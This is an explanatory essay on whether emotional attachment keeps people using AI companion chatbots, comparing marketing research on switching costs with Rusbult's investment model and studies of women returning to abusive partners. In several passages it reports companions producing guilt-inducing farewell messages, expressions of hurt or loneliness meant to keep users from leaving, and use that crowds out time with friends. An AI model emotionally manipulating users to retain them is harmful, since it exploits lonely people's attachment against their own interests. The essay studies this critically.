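# Emotional attachment as a barrier to leaving AI companions

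## What switching barriers and companion chatbots are

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system used as a friend, partner or confidant. One of the sixteen young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of people who had romances with chatbots, started using the companion app Replika while studying for a mathematics exam she dreaded. Texting her companion became a nightly ritual, and for those weeks she gave up video games and calls with her friends. After the exam, she felt she no longer needed the support and decided to delete the app. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which draws on the same interviews, reports that she then had a farewell conversation with the companion, which "made me second-guess everything". She still left, but when she logged back in several years later to look up old chats for the study, the companion told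 her it had missed her.

In marketing research, a switching barrier is anything that makes it costly or hard for a customer to leave a provider. Some barriers are emotional. On this view, customers stay partly because leaving would break a bond or make them lose part of their identity. Does this also apply to people attached to companion chatbots, and if so, does attachment keep them using a chatbot that harms them?

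### Switching barriers

A switching barrier can keep a customer who would otherwise leave, whereas a satisfied customer stays because the service is good. Some barriers come from the market, as when a town has only one internet provider. Most of the research concerns switching costs, the economic and psychological costs that a customer perceives in changing providers. Because perception matters, a customer who wrongly believes that changing banks takes a month of paperwork is as likely to stay as one for whom it really does.

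*The Impact of Service Characteristics on the Switching Costs-Customer Loyalty Link*, by Blut, Beatty and colleagues, describes three types of switching costs. Thomas Burnham, Judy Frels and Vijay Mahajan proposed these types in 2003, in a study that linked all three to customers' intention to stay.

Procedural costs are the time and effort of switching providers. The customer has to find other providers, judge whether they are better, set up the new service and learn how to use it. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to compare accounts, redirect their salary and regular payments, and get used to a different app.

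Financial costs are the benefits and past spending that a customer loses by leaving. A frequent flyer who changes airlines may give up a free upgrade and start again at the bottom of another loyalty scheme.

Relational costs are the emotional discomfort of breaking bonds and of losing an identity tied to the provider. A woman who has told the same hairdresser about her life for ten years feels this discomfort when she moves to a cheaper salon, though she may face no other significant barrier to switching.

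Relational cost has two facets, because a customer can be tied to a person or to a brand. A hairdresser's client who switches salons loses her relationship with the hairdresser, but if the hairdresser took a job at the salon next door, the client could follow her there and lose very little. A motorcyclist who has ridden Harley-Davidsons all his life, and thinks of himself as a Harley rider, would lose a relationship with the brand if he bought a Honda, even if he had never known anyone at the dealership.

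A companion chatbot does not fit neatly under either facet. Like the hairdresser, it is what the user talks to and confides in, but it is also the product, so it cannot move to a competitor as a hairdresser can. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts about lost companions in five Reddit communities and found that users separate the companion from the infrastructure that runs it. The loss of a person is therefore the closer comparison, because a user can resent the company and still be devoted to the companion.

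Some users also worry that leaving would harm the companion, a concern the typology doesn't cover. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, reproduce a post by a Replika user who had read that deleting an account erases the companion and would not risk it. "I care what happens to my friend", the user wrote. Leaving a human service provider, such as a hairdresser, doesn't raise this worry because the provider continues to exist.

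### Companion chatbots and how many people use them

Knox and colleagues define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. Companion chatbots defined this way can't be counted from app store listings, but a definition based on marketing would leave out general assistants that people use as companions. Of the sixteen people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, six had their romance with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The others used products such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have often written.

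Estimates of chatbot use depend on which uses a survey includes. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots for any purpose, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a narrower figure from a May 2026 survey, in which 27% of US adult internet users had used a language model for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. This measure is still broad, because its seven qualifying purposes include amusing oneself, the most common at 66% of the group. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. ChatGPT was the most popular product in the group, used by 83%, while 8% used Character.AI.

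Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), also from May, gives higher numbers for companion apps by name, with 35% of 1,000 US adults having tried one and 8% calling themselves frequent users. These results are hard to reconcile with the small share for Character.AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

People in the UK also use general assistants more than companion products for companionship and emotional support. Before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults about their AI use. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. For these purposes, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a product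 designed for companionship.

Teenagers use companions more. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, that 52% of US teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Character.AI alone had 20 million monthly users that year. The company has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

Most of these people could probably leave without much trouble. When the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the 27% in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% said they would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% would miss it a lot. One respondent would have "zero emotional response" to swapping the current tool for a better one. Attachment as a barrier therefore concerns a minority of users, but the total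 number of users is very large.

### Attachment, and what it is easily confused with

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness, comfort and security from a figure and is distressed by separation. Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adult couples. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a working paper in which Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard, applies the theory's four markers to chatbots.

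- **Closeness.** The person wants to stay near the figure, physically or in mind. In one study of fourteen Replika users, people made the companion part of their lunch break or their bedtime.
- **Safe haven.** Under stress, the person goes to the figure for comfort. One student in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* sought out his companion after long days of exam revision.
- **Secure base.** The person draws enough security from the bond to go off and do other things, like a toddler who explores the playground because a parent is sitting on the bench.
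- **Separation distress.** The person feels sad or anxious when access to the figure ends. A DeepSeek user in the same interviews lost a long conversation after an update, and each time she looked for it and found nothing, it felt like "another major blow".

Separation distress is the marker closest to a relational switching cost, but users feel that distress once the figure is gone, whereas the switching cost is the distress they expect while deciding whether to leave. They can overestimate or underestimate how much they will feel. A secure base should instead make it easier for a user to close the app and spend the evening with friends.

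Researchers dispute whether bonds with chatbots count as attachment or addiction, and everyday speech confuses both with several other things, the simplest of which is liking. A user may find a chatbot charming and forget it the next day. Kirk and colleagues measured liking and separation distress separately. Over four weeks with a chatbot they had made warm and friendly, users' liking fell while their separation distress rose.

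Frequent use is also a poor sign of emotional attachment, because many people use ChatGPT every working day without feeling attached to it.

Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot to regulate one's feelings. It often goes with attachment, but a person can have one without the other. A respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgment, and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." Presumably another chatbot that listened in the same way would serve this person just as well. Conversely, someone may be fond of a companion and miss it when it is unavailable, but still have other ways of calming down. De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that brings anxiety, and he does not treat attachment as harmful in itself.

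Problematic use is behavior in which the user loses control over the habit, neglects other activities or carries on despite harm. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post whose writer talked to bots until the early morning despite having work a few hours later, stopped writing fan fiction and replaced dating with the chats. This person also grew attached to one bot. But of the paper's three types of addiction, which are escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", only companionship is by definition a relationship. Someone who loses a night's sleep to role-play may be hooked on the story and care little for any character in it.

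### Ending a session, switching and quitting

"Leaving" a companion can mean ending a session, switching products, or quitting companion chatbots altogether. A user who ends a session closes one conversation, with the intention or at least the possibility of coming back. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees did this whenever he left for school, and his companion would ask to hear about his day in the evening. A user who switches moves from one companion product to another. Another interviewee, a man of 24, had used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid and compared them by their features. He said that Nomi made more lifelike photographs than Replika and that Kindroid allowed explicit ones. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that one user quit altogether after her "last AI boyfriend broke down", having concluded that no AI could go on meeting her needs.

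In all of these, the user decides. In a forced ending, a company or government takes the companion away by shutting down the service or changing the model behind it. This can show how strong the bond was, but the user faced no barrier to leaving because they had no decision to make.

Marketing researchers had little reason to separate switching from quitting, because people who leave a bank, for example, nearly always open an account at another one. But people do give up AI companions altogether, and what keeps them from quitting may not keep them from switching. A bond with a particular character makes both hard. A need for company makes quitting hard but leaves switching easy, because another companion might meet the need just as well.

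The effort of bringing a new companion up to date deters people from switching companions but not from quitting altogether. It may even push people towards quitting. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* complained of the time and thought it took to retrain a new AI each time an old one broke down, and some stopped trying. A message that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodnight mainly affects the current session. It may keep her talking for another ten minutes without affecting whether she still uses the app months later.

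It is also hard to tell at the time whether someone has quit, because they can reinstall a deleted app in a minute. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) includes a post by a teenager who had quit Character.AI "about a week ago", too recently to know whether it would last. Of the sixteen people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, seven had broken up with a companion, and five of them later went back.

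### Painful to leave and unable to leave

The *"Death" of a Chatbot* paper opens with a post by a married man who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He noticed how much time he was spending in that world, thought of his wife and children, and uninstalled the app. "Now I feel empty", he wrote. Leaving the relationship plainly hurt him, but he left anyway. His grief is good evidence that he had formed a bond, but we can't tell from the post whether he would have left sooner without it.

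Other users describe something closer to being stuck. A Kindroid user told Chen and Hiniker that he had wanted to leave the platform but could not stick to the decision because his companions' animated faces seemed so alive. He hid his use from artist friends who objected to AI, hated lying to them, and said he could not stop. He may have meant that he had lost control, or that each time he considered leaving, he decided the loss would be too great. Only the second is a switching cost in the marketing sense, where a customer compares what he would gain by leaving with what he would give up.

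A third possibility is that the companion still gives the user something she wants. One Character.AI user, a 21-year-old student, said of her bond with a companion, "I know it's bad", and felt guilty that she couldn't separate herself from it. She had started using it when she was lonely at university, with no family nearby, and said she keeps going back because everyone else in her life is so busy. That would be a reason to want the companion even if leaving were easy. Counting only who stayed does not distinguish this reason from a barrier to leaving.

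## Whether relational costs keep dissatisfied customers

Marketing researchers distinguish contented customers from trapped ones by asking the same people how satisfied they are and how much they think they would lose by leaving, then checking how well each answer predicts whether they stay. Customers with low satisfaction and a strong bond are the most relevant to questions about harmful companions.

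### The 2003 study of credit card and telephone customers

Burnham, Frels and Mahajan, who proposed the three types of switching cost, tested them on 158 credit card customers and 144 long-distance telephone customers. Their measure of relational costs covered losing a relationship with staff and losing one with the brand. Few people know anyone at their credit card company, so the relational cost for credit card customers probably came mostly from the brand. The researchers measured satisfaction with a standard scale covering overall satisfaction, whether the service meets expectations and how close it comes to an ideal provider. The outcome was the customer's stated intention to stay.

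Together, procedural, financial and relational switching costs explained more of the variation in customers' intention to buy again than satisfaction did. Relational costs had the strongest association with that intention (.30, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), followed by procedural costs (.20) and financial costs (.15). These figures come from *How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction, Repurchase Intentions* (2015), a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Markus Blut, Carly Frennea, Vikas Mittal and David Mothersbaugh.

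Burnham and his colleagues had also expected switching costs and satisfaction to interact, meaning that the effect of one would depend on the level of the other. They found no sign of this, and the two effects simply added up. If a card company keeps making billing errors, a customer who has been proud of the card for twenty years is still more inclined to stay than one without that attachment, by the same margin as if the bills had been perfect. But the errors reduce both customers' wish to stay by the same amount. On this model, a bond keeps some unhappy customers from leaving, but bad enough service will drive out even a devoted one.

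Rice Business' *Making Beautiful Music*, a summary for managers of the later meta-analysis, treats the 2003 study as having left open whether high switching costs could discourage an unhappy customer from leaving. This slightly understates the study's result, since two effects that add up imply that high switching costs discourage unhappy customers somewhat. Still, with only 302 customers, the study could easily have missed a modest interaction.

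### Whether a bond makes people forgive poor service

Later researchers disagreed about whether switching costs change how much satisfaction matters. In *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs*, Nagengast, Evanschitzky and colleagues (2014) counted 47 samples in which this had been tested. Satisfaction mattered less when switching costs were high in 21 samples and more in 10, and there was no detectable difference in the other 16. A statistical test could not rule out that the three results were equally common.

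The 2015 meta-analysis had far more data, with 178 samples and 133,734 customers. Its correlations, corrected for measurement error, were as follows.

| | Intention to buy again | Actual repeat purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Relational costs | .41 | .43 |
| Procedural costs | .30 | .14 |
| Financial costs | .26 | .11 |
| Satisfaction | .64 | .41 |

The correlation of .43 between relational costs and actual purchases is large, but it comes from only three studies with a total of 727 customers. The correlation of .41 with intentions comes from 21 results, though part of it reflects satisfaction, because people who are fond of a company or its staff also tend to be satisfied with the service. When Blut and his co-authors put all the predictors into one model, relational costs had a coefficient of .17 for intentions, compared with .55 for satisfaction. Their total effects on actual purchases were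 close, at .29 and .26.

They then divided the samples into industries with high and low relational costs. Satisfaction had a coefficient of .72 for the intention to buy again in the low group and .51 in the high group. For actual purchases the coefficients were .38 and .20, so satisfaction had only about half as much effect on purchases where relational costs were high.

Rice Business describes this as customers being more forgiving of a company's lapses when they like it and its employees. That is a reasonable reading, but the analysis didn't measure forgiveness. It also compared industries, which differ in much more than the strength of their bonds with customers. Financial costs soften the effect of dissatisfaction too. In the same analysis, the effect of satisfaction on actual purchases fell even further where financial costs were high, from .44 to .18.

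### Positive and negative switching costs

One attempt to explain the conflicting results starts from a distinction that Jones and colleagues drew in 2007 and Nagengast and colleagues adopt. A positive switching cost is a benefit the customer gives up by leaving, such as loyalty points or special treatment. A negative switching cost is a loss suffered during the move, such as an afternoon spent on forms. Jones and colleagues classed relational costs as positive because the constraint comes from something the customer enjoys and would lose by leaving, such as chats with a familiar hairdresser.

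The classification matters because, according to prospect theory, people feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size. Nagengast and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who is happy with her hairdresser but curious about another salon. A slightly longer journey to the new salon is a loss and puts her off. Missing a short chat with her usual hairdresser is only a forgone gain, so she may try the new salon anyway.

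From this they derive two opposing effects. When switching costs are very low, even satisfied customers leave out of boredom or curiosity, so satisfaction poorly predicts who stays. Modest costs deter these customers from leaving, and satisfaction becomes a better predictor. They call this the amplifying effect. As costs rise further, dissatisfied customers also begin to stay, and satisfaction becomes a poor predictor again. This is the lock-in effect, which is the one relevant to harm. Together the two effects form an inverted U, in which satisfaction matters most at moderate switching costs. Even small negative costs deter satisfied customers from leaving, so the curve for negative costs should consist mostly of the decline.

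The evidence on relational costs was thin. Nagengast and colleagues found an inverted U among 276 customers of a European bank, but it fell just short of statistical significance. They found none among 214 business customers of a cleaning company.

### Friends on the staff and loyalty to the store

Evanschitzky, Stan and Nagengast (2021), in *Strengthening the satisfaction loyalty link*, suspected that the confusion came from treating the two facets of relational cost as one. They agreed that losing a brand is a forgone benefit, such as the prestige someone gives up by moving from Apple to Android. But they argued that losing a friend on the staff is a real loss, because the customer sacrifices the time and effort put into the friendship, and ending it can bring sadness and guilt. They therefore moved personal bonds to the negative side of Jones and colleagues' division.

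They tested this on 15,120 regular customers of three American department stores. Shoppers rated statements about the personal facet, such as having a friendship with at least one employee, and the brand facet, such as liking the store's image. They measured loyalty by averaging shoppers' ratings of how likely they were to be shopping there in six months and how likely they were to recommend the store.

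Both facets went with higher loyalty, the brand facet more strongly. They also changed how much satisfaction mattered, and in the shapes the researchers had predicted. From their estimates, leaving out one term too small to distinguish from zero, the effect of one extra point of satisfaction on loyalty is

0.197 − 0.028*B* − 0.004*B*² − 0.017*P*

where *B* is the strength of the shopper's brand bond and *P* that of the personal bond, both counted in points above the average shopper. For personal bonds the effect is a straight line downwards, so every extra point of friendship makes satisfaction matter a little less. For brand bonds it is an inverted U. But the top of the curve lies 3.5 points below the average, where satisfaction has an effect of about 0.25. At the average it has already fallen to 0.20, and three points above the average it is below 0.08. The two facets therefore behave differently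 only among shoppers who care little about the brand. Among strongly bonded shoppers, either kind of bond makes satisfaction matter less.

A shopper who is four points less satisfied than average, but has ordinary bonds, has a predicted loyalty about 0.8 below average. If her personal bond is three points stronger than average, the shortfall is about 0.4. If her brand bond is three points stronger instead, she is predicted to be slightly more loyal than the average shopper. These predictions come from a fitted curve, and the sample may have included few such shoppers. But the last prediction fits the theory that a customer's bond can outweigh her dissatisfaction.

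The measures are a weaker point. A shopper who likes a store's image has not necessarily thought about how it would feel to lose it, and Evanschitzky and colleagues acknowledge that their questions could capture potential losses better. The loyalty score also averages future shopping and recommending, which can differ in a trapped customer. In *Relating Switching Costs to Positive and Negative Word-of-Mouth*, Lee and Romaniuk (2009) surveyed 395 mobile phone customers in Singapore and separated "captive" customers, who wanted to leave but faced high costs, from "calculative" ones, who faced the same costs but did not want to leave. The captive customers were strongly inclined to warn other people off their provider. A captive shopper would score high on future shopping and low on recommending, so her average would suggest moderate loyalty.

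If a companion user's bond with a character works like a customer's friendship with an employee, then as the bond grows, satisfaction should matter less and less to whether the user stays, without first mattering more. But the comparison is loose, because customers rarely confide in a department store employee as often as users may confide in a companion.

### How many customers stay who would otherwise have left

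The results so far mostly concern how loyal customers feel. Associations with switching itself are much smaller. Pick and Eisend pooled 170 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of −.09 between switching costs of all types and switching, meaning that people who see higher costs switch less. Blut, Evanschitzky and colleagues (2015), in *Securing Business-to-Business Relationships*, report the breakdown by market as −.113 for consumers and −.065 for business customers.

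Switching costs have a correlation of −.113 with switching among consumers, which means they account for about 1.3% of the variation. That percentage makes the effect sound negligible, which is a bit misleading when few people leave. Suppose that 10% of a company's customers leave each year, and that half see high barriers and half see low ones. With this correlation, about 13 in 100 customers leave from the low-barrier group and about 7 in 100 from the high-barrier group. If the barriers cause the difference, they prevent nearly half the departures that would otherwise occur in the high-barrier group. The correlation is still almost useless for predicting what one person will do, because the great majority of both groups stay.

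The average also covers settings with different results. Blut and colleagues' study of service characteristics reports that Pick and Eisend found a correlation of −.108 for services and +.054 for goods. Blut and colleagues' own meta-analysis, of 33,268 service customers, found that loyalty was more closely associated with the benefits and bonds a company creates (.34) than with the effort of switching (.26). The association for benefits and bonds was weaker in online services than offline, which is a reason for caution in applying any of these figures to an app.

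Pick and Eisend's figures are much lower than those of the 2015 meta-analysis, partly because most of the studies in that analysis asked about intentions to buy again. When Blut, Frennea, Mittal and Mothersbaugh looked only at actual repeat purchases, the correlation for all switching costs together fell from .30 to .14, not far from Pick and Eisend's result. Blut and colleagues also corrected their figures upwards to allow for unreliable questionnaires.

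Very few studies have checked relational costs against records of who left. In *Securing Business-to-Business Relationships*, Blut and colleagues interviewed 184 business customers of a European chemicals supplier and used the supplier's records of which ones had stopped ordering over twelve months. Customers who reported higher relational costs were less likely to have left (coefficient −.165), while the other two types of cost were not associated with leaving. Satisfaction and all three types of cost together explained 8.5% of the variation. But the interviews took place after some customers had left. A buyer who has dropped a supplier may well play down how close the relationship was, which would produce the same association even if the relationship had never kept anyone from leaving.

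Nagengast and colleagues matched a survey of about 1,800 customers of a European food retailer with their loyalty card spending over a full year. For shoppers with average switching costs, one more point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with about €123 more in annual spending. For shoppers who rated switching costs above 4.85 out of 7, satisfaction had no detectable effect on spending. Lock-in should produce this pattern in real purchases, but the survey measured the difficulty of switching in general, so the result doesn't show whether relational bonds were responsible.

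### Intentions, departures and harm

Most of this research relies on customers' stated intentions, which are a doubtful substitute for records of whether they left. Of 42 results that Nagengast and colleagues compared, 38 used reported intentions and only 4 used objective purchase records. Stated intentions could overstate or understate how many customers leave. Nagengast and colleagues cite earlier work by Zauberman, who found that people asked about future switching underestimate how much switching costs will affect them. If that holds for relational costs, surveys of intentions would understate how much bonds keep customers from leaving.

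These studies also included few unhappy people. The food retailer's customers rated their satisfaction at an average of 6.35 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.67, so even someone two standard deviations below the average scored about 5, still above the midpoint. Nagengast and colleagues concede that dissatisfied customers may be underrepresented in their samples. Much of the evidence about "low" satisfaction therefore comes from people who were mildly pleased. The clearest report of dissatisfied customers staying is a survey of British bank customers that Lee and Romaniuk cite, and those customers stayed because of the time, effort and uncertainty of changing banks, not because of relational bonds.

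None of these studies measured whether a service was damaging someone's sleep, work or marriage, or whether a bond would keep the person using it if it was. A poor department store leaves its customers annoyed and perhaps out of pocket, and the usual remedy is to shop elsewhere. The satisfaction scales would not necessarily detect more serious harm, because they measure whether customers think the service is good and meets their expectations. Someone who talks to a companion until four in the morning and is failing her courses could truthfully give it full marks. She would then count as a satisfied customer whose staying needed no further explanation.

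## Why people stay in relationships that harm them

Psychologists have studied women who go back to partners who beat them. Much of this research uses the investment model, which the American psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed in her 1978 dissertation. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) traces the idea to a road trip in 1976, when Rusbult's passenger asked her why people stick with their partners. Rusbult went over what psychologists knew about attraction, but her passenger asked again because this explained why people like each other, not why they stay.

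### Satisfaction, alternatives and investments

In Rusbult's model, people stay because they are committed. Commitment combines the intention to continue a relationship, a long-term view of it, and a feeling of attachment in the everyday sense. It rises with satisfaction and investments, and falls as alternatives improve.

Satisfaction is how good or bad the relationship makes a person feel, which depends largely on whether the partner meets their most important needs. The quality of alternatives is how attractive the person finds their best option outside the relationship. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) counts friends, family and life on one's own as alternatives, as well as other partners. For a companion user, the alternatives include switching to another companion and quitting altogether.

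Investments are resources tied to a relationship that a person would lose, or that would lose value, if it ended. People put some in directly, such as time, effort and private confessions. Others build up along the way, such as mutual friends, children, a shared home or a sense of oneself as half of a couple. Plans for the future can work similarly. Rusbult and her co-authors cite a 2008 study by Goodfriend and Agnew in which couples' plans predicted commitment even after accounting for what they had already invested. This may explain why people who met a few months ago can be very committed.

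Rhatigan (2002), in *Effect of Received Social Support on Battered Women's Commitment*, writes the model as an equation:

COM = SAT − ALT + INV

Here COM stands for commitment, SAT for satisfaction, ALT for the quality of alternatives and INV for investments. A man who no longer enjoys his marriage and has met someone he likes better may still be committed to it because he would lose his house and half his friends if he left.

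A relational switching cost is closest to an investment, but investments also include things that have nothing to do with feelings for a partner, such as a house. An emotional bond can also count toward commitment more than once, because a person enjoys it now (satisfaction) and would lose it by leaving (investment). A high commitment score therefore doesn't show how much of the commitment comes from the bond.

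### How well the model predicts who stays

Le and Agnew (2003), in *Commitment and its theorized determinants*, pooled 52 studies with 11,582 participants. Commitment correlated .68 with satisfaction, −.48 with the quality of alternatives and .46 with investments. A model with all three factors explained 61% of the variation in commitment. In that model, satisfaction had a coefficient of .51, about twice the size of those for alternatives (−.22) and investments (.24). Tran, Judge and Kashima later repeated the analysis with 50,427 participants in *Commitment in relationships*. The three factors explained 54% of the variation, according to *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults*, and satisfaction was again the strongest predictor.

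These percentages concern how committed people feel. Le and Agnew examined whether people actually stayed, using 12 studies of 1,720 people in total, some of which were about jobs rather than partners. The correlation between commitment and staying was .47, so commitment accounted for about 22% of the variation in who stayed. That is a strong result for this kind of research, but many committed people still left and many uncommitted people stayed.

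Most of the evidence is correlational, and the causes probably run both ways. Committed people tend to play down attractive alternatives, and when they have doubts, they deny their partner's bad qualities. Commitment may therefore be part of why their alternatives seem poor. A few experiments avoid this problem. In two of them, Agnew and colleagues varied how they described the American "war on terror". Support for continuing it was strongest when the descriptions made the results sound good, the diplomatic alternatives sound poor and the investments, including casualties, sound large. Past losses can apparently make people more willing to continue, at least with a policy.

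Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, followed people in dating relationships and found that their satisfaction rose with the relationship's rewards but did not change significantly with its costs. Users of AI companions could likewise stay satisfied even as the relationship harms them more.

### Women who returned to abusive partners

Many psychologists once looked for something wrong with women to explain why they stayed with violent men. Some followers of Freud proposed that these women had an unconscious need for pain. The investment model made another explanation possible, that a woman unhappy with her partner stays because she has no better alternative and would lose too much by leaving.

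Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, tested this with data from intake interviews at a shelter for battered women. Anderson and Saunders (2003), in their review *Leaving an Abusive Partner*, give the sample as 100 residents, with follow-ups 3, 6 and 12 months after they left the shelter. Rusbult and Martz measured alternatives by each woman's education, income, employment and access to transport. They measured investments by whether she was married, how long the relationship had lasted and how many children she had, and satisfaction by the severity of the abuse and her feelings for her partner.

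Rusbult and Martz found that abused women were more committed to their relationships if they had poor economic alternatives, had invested more and were less dissatisfied, for example because the abuse had been less severe. More committed women were more likely to go straight back to their partners, and commitment also predicted women's decisions at all three follow-ups. Returning was strongly related to alternatives and investments, but only weakly or not at all to satisfaction, depending on the measure. Rusbult and Martz called this situation "nonvoluntary dependence".

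The study is evidence that people stay in relationships that harm them and that they don't much enjoy, but it is weaker evidence that an emotional bond keeps them there. Marriage and children are legal and practical ties as well as emotional ones, and a woman who loathes her husband still has to think about custody. Commitment also includes the intention to stay, so it is not very surprising that it predicted who went back.

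Later studies broadly support the model. Rhatigan and Axsom (2006), in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, found that satisfaction, alternatives and investments each contributed separately to commitment. For her earlier dissertation, Rhatigan asked 51 women in domestic violence shelters what help they had received from people around them. Women who had received more practical help, such as money or services, were less committed to their partners. Sympathy, advice and time spent together made no detectable difference. *Running on empty* describes a questionnaire for nonvoluntary dependence, developed over three studies. Scores were associated with commitment, investments and alternatives but not with satisfaction, so whether people report being stuck apparently doesn't depend on how happy they are.

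### Fear, money and coercion

An obvious objection to emotional explanations for staying is that many women can't afford to leave or are afraid to. Anderson and Saunders found that income was possibly the strongest predictor of leaving across the studies they reviewed, even after researchers controlled for psychological factors. In a 1984 study, whether a woman had a job predicted her decision better than whether she still had positive feelings about the relationship.

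Another of the reviewed studies, by Lesser, compared the reasons women gave with their circumstances. Only 15% of the women said they had gone back because of economic dependence or the need for a place to live, yet income was the best single predictor of who left. Anderson and Saunders suggest that a woman may find it less disturbing to believe she is staying for the good parts of the relationship than because she is trapped. Companion users face different pressures, but interviews with them could mislead in a similar way. A user who says he stays with a chatbot because he loves it may in fact love it but stay for another reason.

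In two of the reviewed studies, women who mentioned love for their partner were less likely to leave. In Lesser's own study, low attachment to the abuser was one predictor of staying away.

Women also have good reason to fear leaving. In *When Ending the Relationship Doesn't End the Violence*, Fleury, Sullivan and Bybee (2000) interviewed women over the two years after they left a shelter. Former partners assaulted more than a third of them in that time. Short of violence, many abusers use coercive control, which *The Rural Ecological Framework of Intimate Partner Violence (RE‐IPV)* describes as repeated degradation, threats, surveillance and restriction of resources such as money, family or work. The need for housing can be enough by itself to make a woman stay. One woman in *The Impact of Intimate Partner Violence on Homelessness and Returns to Housing* doubted that she would get help with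 a home of her own and decided to stay with her husband, saying, "At least I have a place."

A chatbot can do very little to force a user to stay. It can't hit anyone, turn up at a new address, empty a joint account or sue for custody, and deleting an app doesn't leave anyone homeless. The financial cost of leaving is usually limited to what the user has spent on a subscription and extras. The company may hold years of intimate confessions, and a user could reasonably worry about a leak, but staying would not protect her from one.

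An AI companion can put emotional pressure on a user who wants to leave by producing messages that express hurt or loneliness, and a user who believes them may feel responsible. A companion can also isolate a user without forbidding her to see her friends, by taking up evenings she would have spent with them. As those friendships lapse, her alternatives to the companion get worse.

According to traumatic bonding theory, abuse itself strengthens the bond when a more powerful partner alternates between mistreatment and kindness. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, a study of 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, found that extreme intermittent maltreatment and large differences in power were associated with stronger attachment to the former partner, both just after the separation and six months later. The theory fits most AI companions badly, because people generally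 describe them as reliably kind. It might fit better where a companion turns cold without warning and then becomes affectionate again.

Leaving a chatbot should be much easier than leaving an abusive partner because violence, housing and custody are not obstacles. Emotional ties may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining difficulty. But the rates at which women return to violent men can't be used to estimate how many people return to a chatbot.

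### Commitment among 29 Replika users

Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick applied the investment model to AI companions in a 2025 paper, *Love, marriage, pregnancy*. Petrova (2025) reports in *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* that they recruited 29 people aged 16 to 72 from online Replika communities who considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. The participants answered open-ended questions in writing, and the researchers looked for recurring themes. Twenty were men and nine were women, according to Mendelson (2025) in *What It's Like To Date An AI Chatbot*.

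All three parts of the model appear in the participants' answers. Their satisfaction came from feeling loved and desired, and from confiding without fear of judgment. As for alternatives, many had a human partner who did not meet some need, or remembered earlier partners who had treated them badly. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* quotes a 51-year-old man who did not believe a real human could give him the love he had with his Replika. A woman wanted any future human partner to have a character like her Replika's, which could make the alternatives look worse the longer she stayed.

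The investments took real time and feeling, though they were partly imaginary in that no one else would recognise them. Participants held weddings with their companions and role-played pregnancies. One woman edited photographs to show herself and her Replika together. Others told their companions about experiencing sexual abuse or having suicidal thoughts.

Users also trained their companions. A 45-year-old woman said it took her six weeks to get her Replika to treat her the way she liked. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes a loop in which the user's work shapes the chatbot's responses, the responses affect how the user feels, and those feelings lead to more work. This effort therefore makes users more satisfied and gives them more to lose by leaving, whereas a married couple can spend years renovating a house and still be miserable in it. As a result, it is harder to tell whether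 users stay because they are satisfied or because of what they would lose.

Participants missed having a partner with a body, and some mentioned disapproval from other people, both of which reduced commitment. The role of disapproval fits research on human couples, in which the opinions of friends and family predicted commitment in addition to the model's three factors.

In February 2023, Replika's developers temporarily removed erotic role-play, and many companions seemed to become cold. Nearly all the participants were distressed, but many blamed the developers and saw their companion as a fellow victim. One man responded by changing the relationship status to married and role-playing a wedding. Committed people excuse a human partner's faults in a similar way, although in this case a company really was responsible for the change.

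The study shows that people describe their companions in terms that fit the investment model, but it can't show that their investments keep them in the relationship. The researchers recruited in communities of Replika users, where people who have quit are presumably scarce, and 29 written accounts can't separate the effect of one factor from another. Some participants didn't seem to want to leave at all, including a 28-year-old woman who said, "There isn't really any reason I would want to leave him".

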